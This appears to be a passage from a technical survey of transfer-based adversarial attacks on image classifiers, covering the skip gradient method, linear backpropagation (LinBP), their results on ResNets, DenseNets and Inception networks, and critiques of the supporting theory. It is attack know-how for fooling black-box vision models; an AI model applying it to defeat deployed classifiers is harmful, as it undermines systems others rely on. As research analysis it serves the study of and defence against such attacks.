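With $L$ blocks, the weighted average number of modules crossed is $L\gamma/(1+\gamma)$. For the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, this average is 8 with the ordinary gradient (γ = 1), 5.3 with γ = 0.5 and 2.7 with γ = 0.2.

In real networks, gradients differ in size from path to path. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) measured this in a network with 54 residual modules trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. When the gradient was sent through $k$ randomly chosen modules and around the rest, the gradient reaching the input shrank roughly exponentially as $k$ grew. An average path crosses 27 modules, but almost all of the gradient came from the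 0.45% of paths that cross between 5 and 17.

Residual networks already have something like a decay factor. If each module shrinks the gradient by a constant factor, and the gradient crosses 11 modules on average (the middle of the range Veit and colleagues measured), that factor is about 0.26. Multiplying it by γ = 0.5 lowers the average to about 6 modules, and γ = 0.2 lowers it to below 3. This calculation is rough and applies to a small-image network, but it suggests that the skip gradient method exaggerates an existing imbalance.

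### The toy block with decay

In the toy block from the first section, the skip connection passes back $(1, 1)$ and the residual module passes back $(-2, -2)$, so the ordinary gradient is $(-1, -1)$. With γ = 0.2 it becomes

$$(1, 1) + 0.2 \cdot (-2, -2) = (0.6, 0.6)$$

Both signs flip, so the attack now raises both pixels. The flip happens at γ = 0.5, where the two routes cancel exactly. Any larger γ gives the same signs as no decay, so the decay wouldn't affect a sign attack on this block.

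The new direction is wrong for the surrogate. A step of 0.1 moves the input to $(1.1, 1.1)$ and the output to $(1.1, -3.3)$, which lowers the sum of the outputs from −2 to −2.2 when the attacker wanted to raise it. In a full network, the decayed gradient barely weakens the attack on the surrogate. Wu and colleagues' ten-step PGD fooled its surrogate, ResNet-152, on 99.91% of images with the ordinary gradient and on 99.87% with the decayed one. A perturbation budget of ε = 16 is large enough for an iterative attack to fool the surrogate even with a poorer direction, so the attacker can use one that works better on the target.

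### Transfer to ordinary networks

Wu and colleagues tested eight surrogates against Inception-v3, using ten-step PGD with ε = 16/255, a step size of 2/255 and γ = 0.5 throughout. They used 5,000 images that all the surrogates classified correctly. The success rates are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Surrogate | Residual blocks | PGD | PGD with skip gradient | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
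| ResNet-18 | 8 | 23.2 | 28.9 | 5.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 16 | 24.4 | 43.4 | 19.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 22.8 | 36.7 | 13.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 23.0 | 38.4 | 15.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 26.6 | 44.8 | 18.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | dense | 30.7 | 57.4 | 26.7 |
| DenseNet-169 | dense | 30.9 | 60.5 | 29.6 |
| DenseNet-201 | dense | 36.0 | 65.5 | 29.5 |

In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in its block, concatenated rather than added. This gives the gradient many direct routes back to earlier layers. Wu and colleagues estimate that DenseNet-201 has about 30 times as many skip connections for the method to act on as ResNet-152.

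They conclude from this table that a network with more skip connections produces more transferable images. This is true within each of their three families: ResNets with ordinary blocks (18 and 34), ResNets with narrower bottleneck blocks (50, 101 and 152) and DenseNets. It isn't true across families. ResNet-34 scores almost seven points higher than ResNet-50, which has the same number of blocks, and it also beats ResNet-101, which has twice as many. Even within a family, networks with more skip connections are also deeper and have more parameters, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of skip connections. Training networks of the same depth with different numbers of skip connections would be a more direct test.

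The effect of surrogate depth also depends on the target. When Wu and colleagues attacked VGG-19 without decay, success fell as the ResNet surrogates got deeper, whereas deeper surrogates generally did better against Inception-v3 and SENet-154, a 154-layer convolutional network. They suspect that attacks transfer best when the surrogate and target have similar architectures.

Part of the DenseNets' lead in the table also comes from the choice of γ. The value of 0.5 suits DenseNets but is too high for ResNets. With γ = 0.2, ResNet-152 reached 57.2% against Inception-v3, up from 44.8%, which narrowed its gap to DenseNet-201 from 21 points to about eight.

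The gains are much smaller for a single-step attack. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, FGSM succeeded against Inception-v3 31.2% of the time, and decay raised this to 37.9%. With ResNet-152, the rate rose from 25.7% to 29.4%. The overfitting that Dong and colleagues described builds up over many steps, so it makes sense that a method that steers the gradient away from the surrogate's peculiarities would help an iterative attack more.

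Perturbation size explains little of the improvement. Wu and colleagues report a root mean square change per pixel of 6.29 for PGD, 7.71 for PGD with decay and 12.55 for MI-FGSM. Decay makes PGD's perturbations larger, but MI-FGSM's are much larger still, and it transferred less well than PGD with decay from both ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 to every ordinary target they tried.

### Adding the decay to other attacks

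The decay also improves attacks that already transfer better than PGD. From DenseNet-201 to Inception-v3, MI-FGSM succeeded 59.6% of the time, and adding the decay raised this to 81.5%. The success rate of diverse input, an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, rose from 60.0% to 77.7%. MI-FGSM and diverse input together reached 76.7% without the decay and 85.7% with it.

How much momentum adds to the skip gradient method depends heavily on the set-up. In Wu and colleagues' tests from DenseNet-201, it added between 3 and 16 points on the six other networks. In *LGV* (2022), a paper on collecting surrogate weights from around a trained solution, it added between 1.4 and 2.6 points on each of eight targets. Adding random resizing helped much more in that paper. Against Inception-v3, the skip gradient method scored 10.7% alone, 12.1% with momentum and 23.6% with both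 momentum and random resizing. The success rates in *LGV* are far below those in Wu and colleagues' paper, so only the differences are worth comparing, but they suggest that some of the large gains from combining methods don't carry over to every experiment.

The decay also helps when the surrogate is an ensemble. Wu and colleagues crafted adversarial examples on ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 together. Against Inception-v3, the diverse input attack on this ensemble had a success rate of 87.5%, which rose to 93.1% with the decay.

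### Choosing γ without the target

A transfer attacker can't tune γ on the target. Wu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that the best one depended mainly on the surrogate. For ResNets, transfer improved steadily as γ fell to 0.2. For DenseNets, it improved as γ fell to about 0.5 and then got worse. These trends were much the same across targets.

The attacker can therefore choose γ using another network they have. To attack SENet-154 with DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, for example, they can make adversarial images with several values of γ and test them on VGG-19. Wu and colleagues found that γ = 0.5 worked best on both VGG-19 and SENet-154. For their three-network ensemble, they tuned γ for the two ResNets on DenseNet-201, and for DenseNet-201 on ResNet-152.

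Wang, Mo and colleagues found a similar pattern with more networks. The best value for ResNet-50 was again about 0.2, while Inception-v3, which has no skip connections, did best at about 0.6. They used 0.6 for every surrogate in their main experiments, so their results for ResNet-50 probably understate what a tuned attack could do. In one appendix, they write that the target determines the best γ, which contradicts their main text. This looks like a slip, because they then advise tuning γ on a known target before attacking unknown ones, which makes sense only if the best value changes little between targets.

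### Adversarially trained targets

Wu and colleagues also attacked three networks defended by ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial images made on other networks to the training set. The translation-invariant attack, which they describe as designed for defended networks, was the best single attack on these targets. It smooths the input gradient with a small filter to approximate an average over shifted copies of the image. The table gives the average success rate over the three targets, in per cent, after 20 steps.

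| Attack | From ResNet-152 | From DenseNet-201 | From three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.1 | 14.6 | 31.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 20.8 | 26.9 | 48.1 |
| Diverse input | 23.3 | 28.6 | 56.4 |
| Skip gradient | 26.5 | 36.2 | 59.8 |
| Translation-invariant | 43.1 | 39.7 | 72.4 |
| Translation-invariant with skip gradient | 49.8 | 44.3 | 83.5 |

The combination did best in every column. Wu and colleagues say that images from ResNet-152 transferred better to these defended networks than images from DenseNet-201, the opposite of what they saw with ordinary targets. In their results, this holds only for the two attacks that smooth the gradient, and DenseNet-201 was the better surrogate for the other four.

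These defences date from 2018, and networks trained directly against strong attacks are harder to fool. Wang, Mo and colleagues tested several base attacks with and without the decay on three such networks: two ResNet-50s trained with a budget of 4/255 and a more modern convolutional network. The decay never added more than about four percentage points to the success rate. One recent attack's success rate rose from 22.5% to 25.1% against the first ResNet-50, and from 4.7% to 5.5% against the modern network. Since the success rate includes the networks' ordinary mistakes, gains of this size are little evidence of whether the attack threatens such targets.

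### Paths of different lengths

Inception networks have no skip connections, but each block splits into parallel branches of different lengths and then joins their outputs. In one type of Inception-v3 block, one branch is a single convolution, another is a pooling layer followed by a convolution, and the remaining two have two and three convolutions in a row. Wang, Mo and colleagues extend the method by multiplying the gradient by γ at every convolution it passes, which gives the branches these weights:

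$$\gamma, \quad \gamma, \quad \gamma^2, \quad \gamma^3$$

Pooling has no parameters and incurs no decay. Every branch contains at least one factor of γ, and this shared factor only rescales the gradient, so the branches' relative weights are 1, 1, γ and γ². With γ = 0.6, the longest branch has 36% of the weight of the shortest.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and γ = 0.6, the decay raised PGD's success against VGG-16 from 29.7% to 45.4%, and against Inception-v4 from 29.6% to 44.9%. Decaying the gradient only once, along the longest branch, gave 28.9% against VGG-16, slightly below the rate with no decay. In a separate experiment on one Inception block, Wang, Mo and colleagues removed one branch at a time from the backward pass. Transfer to VGG-19 was highest when they removed the branch with three convolutions.

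The same idea works on P-DARTS, a network designed by automated search. Applying γ at every ReLU raised the success rate of an attack that masks parts of the image from 22.6% to 31.9% against VGG-16. Wang, Mo and colleagues also apply the decay to the attention and feed-forward modules of vision transformers.

### Gains on top of recent attacks

Transfer attacks improved a great deal between 2020 and 2025, so a method that helped plain PGD might add nothing to the newer attacks. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Wang, Mo and colleagues combined the decay with 35 attacks. The table shows results for five of them, all with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ε = 16/255, ten steps and γ = 0.6. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent, first without the decay and then with it. ConViT-B is a vision transformer with some features of a convolutional network.

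| Base attack | What it does | VGG-19 | SENet-154 | Inception-v4 | ConViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (2017) | accumulates gradients | 70.8 → 81.0 | 45.5 → 57.1 | 35.5 → 43.7 | 10.4 → 16.1 |
| RFA (2021) | uses a slightly robust surrogate | 88.7 → 94.0 | 75.2 → 83.5 | 66.5 → 75.1 | 36.8 → 51.4 |
| SIA (2023) | transforms each image block differently | 87.4 → 93.1 | 57.2 → 72.4 | 42.4 → 53.1 | 6.6 → 12.4 |
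| BSR (2024) | shuffles and rotates image blocks | 96.7 → 98.5 | 81.6 → 90.7 | 63.7 → 75.7 | 14.4 → 26.4 |
| MFAA (2025) | disrupts features at several layers | 90.3 → 93.5 | 67.9 → 77.9 | 57.1 → 69.5 | 10.1 → 15.0 |

The gains on SENet-154 and Inception-v4 are between 8 and 15 points, even for attacks that already had a high success rate. The strong attacks have less room to improve on VGG-19. The decay also helps when the surrogate has had some adversarial training, which suggests that it has an effect this training doesn't. Transfer to ConViT-B remains poor for most attacks, though the relative gains there are the largest in the table. The gain can be even bigger with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, where SIA's success rate against Inception-v4 rose from 38.3% to 74.3%.

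Wang, Mo and colleagues also ran targeted attacks from ResNet-50 with 300 steps. Against VGG-16, an attack that directly raises the score of the chosen class succeeded 37.9% of the time without the decay and 63.5% with it. A stronger attack that reached 81.9% without the decay gained less than three percentage points from it. The decay also improved PGD at every perturbation budget they tested, from 4 to 16 on the 0–255 scale.

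Individual figures in the extended paper may be unreliable. In its table for a vision transformer surrogate, two rows for different attacks contain the same ten success rates. For one targeted result, the text reports an increase from 39.0% to 47.1%, but the table shows 23.5% to 32.2%. The consistent improvement across many attacks is better evidence than any single figure.

### Why the decay might help

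Wu and colleagues think the method works because of the features that skip connections carry. The early layers of an image classifier respond to low-level patterns such as edges and textures, and the later layers respond to features tied to particular classes. Skip connections bring the low-level features forward to the later layers. Wu and colleagues believe that different networks share more of these low-level features than class-specific ones, so a gradient that comes mostly through skip connections should alter the image in ways that affect many networks. On this view, a very small γ weakens the attack because it discards all the class-relevant information.

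The experiments fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because they show that transfer depends on the gradient's path without measuring which features an attack disturbs. A short path also doesn't necessarily carry low-level information. The path that crosses only the last residual module is as short as the path that crosses only the first, and the method gives them equal weight. If shared low-level features fully explained the improvement, decaying the gradient through the late modules should help much more than decaying it through the early ones. An attacker could check this by decaying each group separately.

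Wang, Mo and colleagues examined the features more closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the input gradient over noisy copies of an image to show which pixels a model depends on. On DenseNet-121, smaller values of γ spread the highlighted area over more of the image, which they interpret as a shift from local to global features. As γ went from 1 to 0.5, ResNet-50's confidence in the true class fell on all four images they show, for instance from 16.8% to 0.6% on one. But four images are very few, and the fall in confidence shows only that the attack transferred better. The interpretation also fits poorly with the original explanation, because edges and textures are themselves local.

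Path length alone might explain the improvement. Every extra module multiplies the gradient by more weights and ReLU masks specific to this surrogate, so the gradient along a short path depends less on the surrogate's particular details. The results on Inception networks favour this simpler explanation, because the decay still helped even though these networks have no skip connections to preserve low-level features. The two explanations are hard to separate in a ResNet, where the shortest paths are the ones that use the most skip connections. Wang, Mo and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument about the distribution of the training data, but they prove it only for a two-dimensional model with one residual block.

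Decay also made one-step FGSM attacks stronger on the surrogate itself. With ε = 16, FGSM's success rose from 71.5% to 76.9% on ResNet-152 and from 81.5% to 87.7% on DenseNet-201. Wu and colleagues found no benefit when ε was below 2, where the exact gradient is still accurate. Over larger steps the loss surface changes, so the exact gradient at the starting point becomes unreliable, while the decayed gradient apparently stays useful over a longer distance. Some of the improvement may therefore come from ignoring the parts of the gradient that change fastest as the image changes, rather than from features that networks share.

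An explanation from game theory points in the same direction. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, treat the change to each pixel as a player in a game, where the reward $v$ is how far the attack raises the best wrong class above the true one. Two changes interact if one contributes more, or less, when the other is present. Averaged over all pairs of the $n$ changes, the interaction is

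$$\frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[v(\Omega) - v(\Omega \setminus \{i\}) - v(\{i\}) + v(\emptyset)\big]$$

where $\Omega$ is the full perturbation. The first two terms measure what change $i$ adds to the finished perturbation, and the last two subtract what it adds to the clean image. If the surrogate responded linearly, the two amounts would be equal and the interaction would be zero. A large value means that the changes work only as a group, which Wang, Ren and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the surrogate. They found that perturbations with larger interactions transferred worse between ResNets and DenseNets, and they argue that the skip gradient method reduces interactions. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) extends the argument to a dozen methods, including ghost networks, and reports that almost all of them have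 this effect.

The proofs in the 2020 paper cover attacks that add up plain gradients, without the sign function or clipping that practical attacks use. A correlation between interaction and transfer could also have another cause. Wang, Ren and colleagues provided better evidence by building an attack that penalises interactions directly. It transferred significantly better than the attack without the penalty. But a mechanism common to momentum, random noise and decayed gradients can't explain why ResNets need a stronger decay than DenseNets, or why the decay helps ResNet-34 so much more than ResNet-18.

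## Linear backpropagation through activation functions

The skip gradient method reweights the paths through a network but keeps the ReLU masks along each path. Linear backpropagation (LinBP) ignores some of those masks in the backward pass, so it also works on networks such as VGG that have no skip connections. The idea comes from an old hypothesis about why adversarial examples transfer.

### The linearity hypothesis

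Engineers choose ReLU and similar units because networks that behave almost linearly are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this near-linearity explains why adversarial examples transfer, because it makes networks trained on one task resemble the same linear classifier, whose weights are similar whichever sample of the data it is trained on. Extreme nonlinearity would not readily explain why different networks assign these examples the same wrong label.

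They tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by making adversarial images on a deep network and giving them to two simpler classifiers. One was a softmax classifier, which is linear, and the other was an RBF network, which responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern and is therefore far from linear. When the deep network and the softmax classifier both mislabelled an image, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network.

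Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer, though not the only one. But 54.3% agreement is still high, since two unrelated classifiers that spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time. They suggest that the RBF network is partly linear too, but perhaps some digits also look alike and most classifiers confuse them.

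A later test found evidence against the hypothesis. A ReLU network is exactly linear within any region of inputs where no unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that finds every boundary between such regions along a straight line, and applies it to the line from an image to its FGSM version, using small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The line crossed many boundaries, whereas it would have crossed none if the hypothesis held strictly. In one set of results, it crossed them 1.36 times as densely (at the median) as a line in a random direction.

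This alone doesn't rule out nearly linear behaviour, because neighbouring regions could have almost the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line and found an average difference of more than 250%. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer regions along such lines, which fits poorly with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

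These results weaken the hypothesis as a description of ordinary networks, but they don't rule out using it to build an attack. Making a surrogate more linear can help an attacker only if the surrogate isn't already almost linear, because otherwise removing its nonlinear parts would change very little.

### Removing ReLUs from the surrogate

Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tried this directly on a VGG-19 surrogate that classified 93.34% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They removed every ReLU from its last two blocks, making the top of the network linear, and then fine-tuned it because the removal had reduced its accuracy. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they made adversarial images and tested them on three other networks (a wide ResNet, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet). The perturbation budget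 was ε = 0.03 on the 0–1 scale, or about 8 on the 0–255 scale.

Transfer rose as fine-tuning repaired the network. For I-FGSM, it peaked around epoch 80, just after a cut in the learning rate, and then fell. Guo and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting. The more linear network was a better surrogate than the original VGG-19 from the first epoch onwards. A network trained from scratch without the same ReLUs was about as good a surrogate as the fine-tuned one.

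The trained-from-scratch network differed in that its images were no better at fooling the original VGG-19 than the other targets, whereas the fine-tuned network's images fooled the VGG-19 much more easily. Fine-tuning therefore kept the modified network close to the original, but this closeness didn't help against other designs.

In a further test, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only the linear blocks and froze everything before them. Transfer improved at first, but then declined for longer and finished below that of the unmodified VGG-19. They attributed this to the frozen network's smaller capacity to learn. The benefit of removing ReLUs thus depends on how well the rest of the network can adapt.

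### Keeping the forward pass

Removing ReLUs makes the surrogate more linear but also less accurate. A network that classifies badly has input gradients unlike those of an accurate target, so removing too many ReLUs hurts transfer. Fine-tuning partly fixes this, but it takes training time, and the attacker has to know when to stop. Guo and colleagues found the best epoch by testing on the targets, which a transfer attacker can't do.

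LinBP avoids the problem by leaving the forward pass alone. The surrogate computes its usual activations, output and loss. On the way back, the attack treats the chosen ReLUs as if they weren't there. For a plain network with weight matrices $W_1, \ldots, W_d$ and ReLU masks $D_1, \ldots, D_{d-1}$, the ordinary gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = W_1^\top D_1 \, W_2^\top D_2 \cdots W_{d-1}^\top D_{d-1} \, W_d^\top \, g$$

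where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the network's output. LinBP from layer $k$ onwards replaces this with

$$\tilde{\nabla}_x J = W_1^\top D_1 \cdots W_{k-1}^\top D_{k-1} \; W_k^\top W_{k+1}^\top \cdots W_d^\top \, g$$

Linear backpropagation keeps the ReLU masks before layer $k$ and removes the later ones, which gives each later ReLU a derivative of 1 everywhere. Later work found that this derivative is not the best choice. The method needs no fine-tuning because predictions still come from the original network.

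In the second formula, the product $W_k^\top \cdots W_d^\top$ is the same for every image. LinBP in effect treats the surrogate's later layers as a linear classifier of the features that the earlier layers compute, which is close to how Goodfellow and colleagues thought networks behave.

The table compares the four ways of computing the gradient on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.03. Each transfer figure is the average success rate (%) over the three other networks.

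| Gradient taken from | FGSM, on VGG-19 | FGSM, transfer | I-FGSM, on VGG-19 | I-FGSM, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-19 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 99.96 | 63.7 |
| ReLUs removed, no fine-tuning | 45.0 | 29.0 | 90.9 | 76.4 |
| ReLUs removed, best fine-tuning epoch | 82.3 | 56.2 | 99.7 | 91.5 |
| LinBP | 92.5 | 57.1 | 100 | 91.2 |

LinBP matches the best fine-tuned network without any training or having to know the best epoch. With I-FGSM, even the damaged network's adversarial images transferred better than those from the original VGG-19, although with FGSM they transferred worse.

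The attacks in the second and fourth rows use the same weights and ignore the same masks, and their early layers behave identically on any given image. Leaving max-pooling aside, their gradients can differ only in $g$. For the usual cross-entropy loss, $g$ is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the true class, so it determines which wrong classes the attack promotes, and by how much. The damaged network gets those probabilities wrong. An accurate forward pass therefore seems to add about 28 points of transfer with FGSM and 15 with I-FGSM, mostly because it identifies the right rival classes.

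In a single step, LinBP also fooled the surrogate itself more often than the exact gradient did, 92.5% of the time against 66.7%. As with the decayed gradient, part of the reason may be that the exact gradient becomes unreliable over a step as large as ε. Guo and colleagues compare LinBP to a known attack on defended networks that replaces a component whose gradients are unhelpful with a smoother substitute, but only in the backward pass.

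### Rescaling the residual branch

LinBP needs an extra step in networks with skip connections. In a residual block, the ordinary derivative is $1 + W_1^\top D\, W_2^\top$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the module's weight matrices, and LinBP would make it $1 + W_1^\top W_2^\top$. In later layers, most entries of $D$ can be zero, so removing $D$ makes the residual module's gradient much larger while the skip connection's stays the same.

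If one hidden unit in four is active and the units' contributions are independent, removing the mask roughly doubles the length of the module's gradient. This has the same effect as the skip gradient method with γ = 2, whereas that method improves transfer by using γ below 1 to shrink the gradient. Across eight blocks, the path through all eight modules would grow by a factor of 256 relative to the path that bypasses them.

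Guo and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the linearised module's derivative by

$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert W_1^\top D\, W_2^\top \rVert_2}{\lVert W_1^\top W_2^\top \rVert_2}$$

so that the block's derivative becomes $1 + \alpha W_1^\top W_2^\top$. The factor restores the module's derivative to its ordinary size but keeps the new direction. Each block has its own α, which comes from the gradients, so the attacker has nothing to tune. If every hidden unit is active, α is 1 and LinBP gives the ordinary gradient.

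The toy block from the first section has one inactive hidden unit. The skip connection passes back $(1, 1)$ as before. In the residual module, multiplying $(1, 1)$ by $B^\top$ gives $(1, -2)$. The ordinary backward pass would now set the first entry to zero, but LinBP keeps it, and multiplying by $A^\top$ gives $(-1, -4)$. Without rescaling, the input gradient is

$$(1, 1) + (-1, -4) = (0, -3)$$

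The ordinary gradient was $(-1, -1)$. An otherwise identical block with its first hidden unit active would have an exact gradient of $(0, -3)$, and another network could easily be in that state for this image.

To find α, compare the module's derivative with and without the mask:

$$BDA = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

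The norm of a matrix here is the most by which it can stretch a vector, which is $2\sqrt{2}$ for the first matrix and 3 for the second. So $\alpha = 2\sqrt{2}/3 \approx 0.94$, and the rescaled gradient is

$$(1, 1) + 0.94 \cdot (-1, -4) \approx (0.06, -2.77)$$

The first entry equals 1 − α, so any α below 1 makes it positive. A sign attack now raises the first pixel and lowers the second. With a step of 0.1, the input becomes $(1.1, 0.9)$ and the output becomes $(1.1, -3.1)$, which still sums to −2. The step leaves the surrogate's loss unchanged, whereas the step from the ordinary gradient raised it by 0.2. As with the skip gradient method, the attacker may have to accept a worse direction on the surrogate.

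### Results on ImageNet

Guo and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the ImageNet surrogate and applied LinBP to the last eight of its 16 blocks. These blocks have ReLUs inside the residual module and another after the addition, and LinBP ignored only those inside the module in the backward pass. The five target models were Inception-v3, DenseNet, MobileNet-v2, PNASNet and SENet, and the test used 5,000 images that all five classified correctly. I-FGSM ran for 300 steps of 1/255, by which point it had stopped improving, and the skip gradient method and LinBP also ran for 300 steps.

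The closest competitor was the intermediate-level attack, which starts from an existing adversarial image, measures how that image shifted the values at one hidden layer, and searches for a perturbation that pushes them as far as possible in the same direction. Guo and colleagues ran it for 100 steps, starting from images produced by I-FGSM. They point out that it discards all the later layers and uses a linear objective, so linearity might also explain some of its success.

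The table gives average success rates over the five targets, in per cent.

| Attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.2 | 38.6 | 63.1 |
| Skip gradient method | 32.0 | 52.1 | 81.4 |
| Intermediate-level attack | 41.0 | 67.8 | 93.2 |
| LinBP | 46.2 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| LinBP with skip gradient method | 52.0 | 78.9 | 97.6 |
| LinBP with intermediate-level attack | 54.2 | 83.6 | 98.5 |
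| All three | 57.6 | 84.7 | 98.7 |

At ε = 0.05, LinBP nearly doubled the success rate of I-FGSM. The gain was at least 33 percentage points on every target and largest on SENet, where success rose from 33.9% to 76.1%. LinBP also beat the skip gradient method by 23 points, even though Guo and colleagues tried nine decay factors for that method and reported the best one. Adding LinBP to stronger base attacks raised their success rates too.

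Combining LinBP with the skip gradient method means multiplying the linearised module's derivative by a decay factor as well as by α. A decay of 0.5 added 3.4 points to LinBP at ε = 0.05, much less than the 13.5 points it added to plain I-FGSM. The two methods may partly correct the same fault, but they are still worth using together.

LinBP helped FGSM much less. On ImageNet at ε = 0.05, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it raised FGSM's transfer success rate only from 36.1% to 39.5%, while the skip gradient method lowered it to 33.1%. On CIFAR-10, with VGG-19 as the surrogate, LinBP raised FGSM's average success rate from 55.1% to 69.8%, so its gains on single-step attacks are not always small.

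Results against defended networks depended on the defence. At ε = 0.05, an Inception network with ensemble adversarial training misclassified 31.3% of LinBP's images and 25.6% of the intermediate-level attack's. A ResNet trained directly on PGD images misclassified 39.9% and 37.8%, respectively. The ResNet misclassified 37.1% of LinBP's images even at ε = 0.03, so many of its errors would probably have occurred without the attack.

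### Where linearisation starts

The attacker has to choose the layer $k$ from which the backward pass skips ReLUs. If $k$ is close to the output, the backward pass skips few ReLU masks and the gradient hardly changes. If $k$ is close to the input, the backward pass also skips masks that shape the features, and the result may not resemble the gradient of any accurate network.

Guo and colleagues varied the layer where LinBP starts, using VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet and testing against three target models in each case. Attack success depended on the layer, as it did for the intermediate-level attack, which also requires the attacker to pick one. At the better layers, LinBP matched or outperformed that attack. For their main comparisons, they used the same layer for both methods, following a guideline that came with the intermediate-level attack.

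These curves show success on the targets, which a real attacker wouldn't see. An attacker could choose the layer using another network they have, as Wu and colleagues did for the decay factor, but that works only if the best layer is similar across targets.

The choice of surrogate also matters. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and PGD as the base attack, LinBP had an average success rate of 87.3% at ε = 16/255, compared with 79.0% for the intermediate-level attack. At ε = 4/255, where the smaller perturbation budget leaves less room to compensate for an inexact gradient, LinBP averaged 19.9% and the intermediate-level attack 23.0%.

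In targeted attacks at ε = 16/255 with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, PGD with the exact gradient made the surrogate predict the chosen label 99.98% of the time, compared with only 4.3% for PGD with LinBP. Transfer was below 1% with either gradient. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LinBP kept a 99.2% targeted success rate on the surrogate and raised transfer from 0.2% to 6.7%. Depending on the architecture, ignoring activation masks can evidently leave the gradient accurate enough to push an image away from its true class but not to steer it toward a particular one.

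### The convergence theory

Guo, one of the three people who proposed LinBP, later tried to explain it mathematically with Li and others. In *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence* (2021), they studied how quickly an attack with LinBP reaches its goal on the surrogate itself.

They consider a two-layer network $V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$ and suppose an ideal adversarial image $x^\star$ exists. The attacker starts from another image and tries to reproduce the network's output at $x^\star$, using the squared difference between the outputs as the loss. The entries of $W$ and $V$ are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the ideal and starting images are also random.

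Averaged over the random weights, and up to a constant factor, the ordinary gradient is

$$(x - x^\star) + \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\Theta\, x^\star - \frac{\lVert x^\star \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert} \sin\Theta \; x\right)$$

where Θ is the angle between $x$ and $x^\star$. With LinBP, the average is just

$$x - x^\star$$

On average, a step against the LinBP gradient therefore moves directly toward the ideal image $x^\star$. The ordinary gradient has an extra term because its masks depend on the current image, while the target output comes from $x^\star$, which activates different units. This term vanishes when the two images point in the same direction.

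The first theorem follows from this difference. If $x^{(t)}$ is the image after $t$ steps with the ordinary gradient and $\tilde{x}^{(t)}$ the image after $t$ steps with LinBP, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x^\star - \tilde{x}^{(t)} \rVert_1 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x^\star - x^{(t)} \rVert_1$$

so the LinBP image is at least as close to the ideal one on average. The result needs a small step size. More exactly, at every step up to $t$, the accumulated effect of the extra term must stay smaller than the distance still to cover in each coordinate. Li and colleagues note that this condition is easier to meet in a short attack than in a long one.

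The proof's assumptions are far from the conditions of a real attack. The simple average above depends on the weights being independent random numbers, which trained weights aren't. The proof also uses the average gradient at every step, but that average doesn't account for the image depending on the weights after the first step. Finally, the proof assumes the attacker is aiming for a single ideal image, whereas an ordinary untargeted attacker only tries to raise the loss.

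Li and colleagues supported the theorem with experiments. In a simulation with the random network, LinBP's gradient was about 1.65 times as long as the ordinary one, which could explain its faster progress. They therefore repeated the test with gradients scaled to the same length, and LinBP still got closer to the ideal image. On real CIFAR-10 networks, where I-FGSM already normalises the gradient, five steps fooled ResNet-50 67.0% of the time with the ordinary gradient and 90.2% with LinBP. With ten steps and ε = 0.05, the figures were 86.3% and 98.7%. After 500 steps, both attacks succeeded on every image.

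A second theorem gives a similar result for training a one-layer network with LinBP. In practice, the benefit appeared mainly in early training and largely vanished with normalised gradients. At a learning rate ten times larger, a small convolutional network failed to converge with LinBP but still converged with ordinary backpropagation.

### Whether faster convergence explains transfer

Li and colleagues ran no transfer experiments, so the link from their theorem to black-box attacks is an inference. The evidence from Guo and colleagues is against it, even though an attack that increases the surrogate's loss faster might be expected to do better on other models too.

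On ImageNet at ε = 0.05, both I-FGSM and LinBP fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate on 100% of images after 300 steps, but the average transfer rate was 38.6% for I-FGSM and 75.5% for LinBP. Speed alone does not seem to explain this gap, because Guo and colleagues ran I-FGSM until more steps stopped helping. Dong and colleagues found that extra steps with the exact gradient can even reduce transfer.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ε = 4/255, PGD fooled the surrogate less often with LinBP than with the exact gradient (96.3% versus 99.96%), but it fooled other networks more often (19.9% versus 12.1%). Faster convergence on the surrogate can't explain this result. Where the success rate on the surrogate is 100%, LinBP could still have raised the surrogate's loss further, because the success rate would hide the difference.

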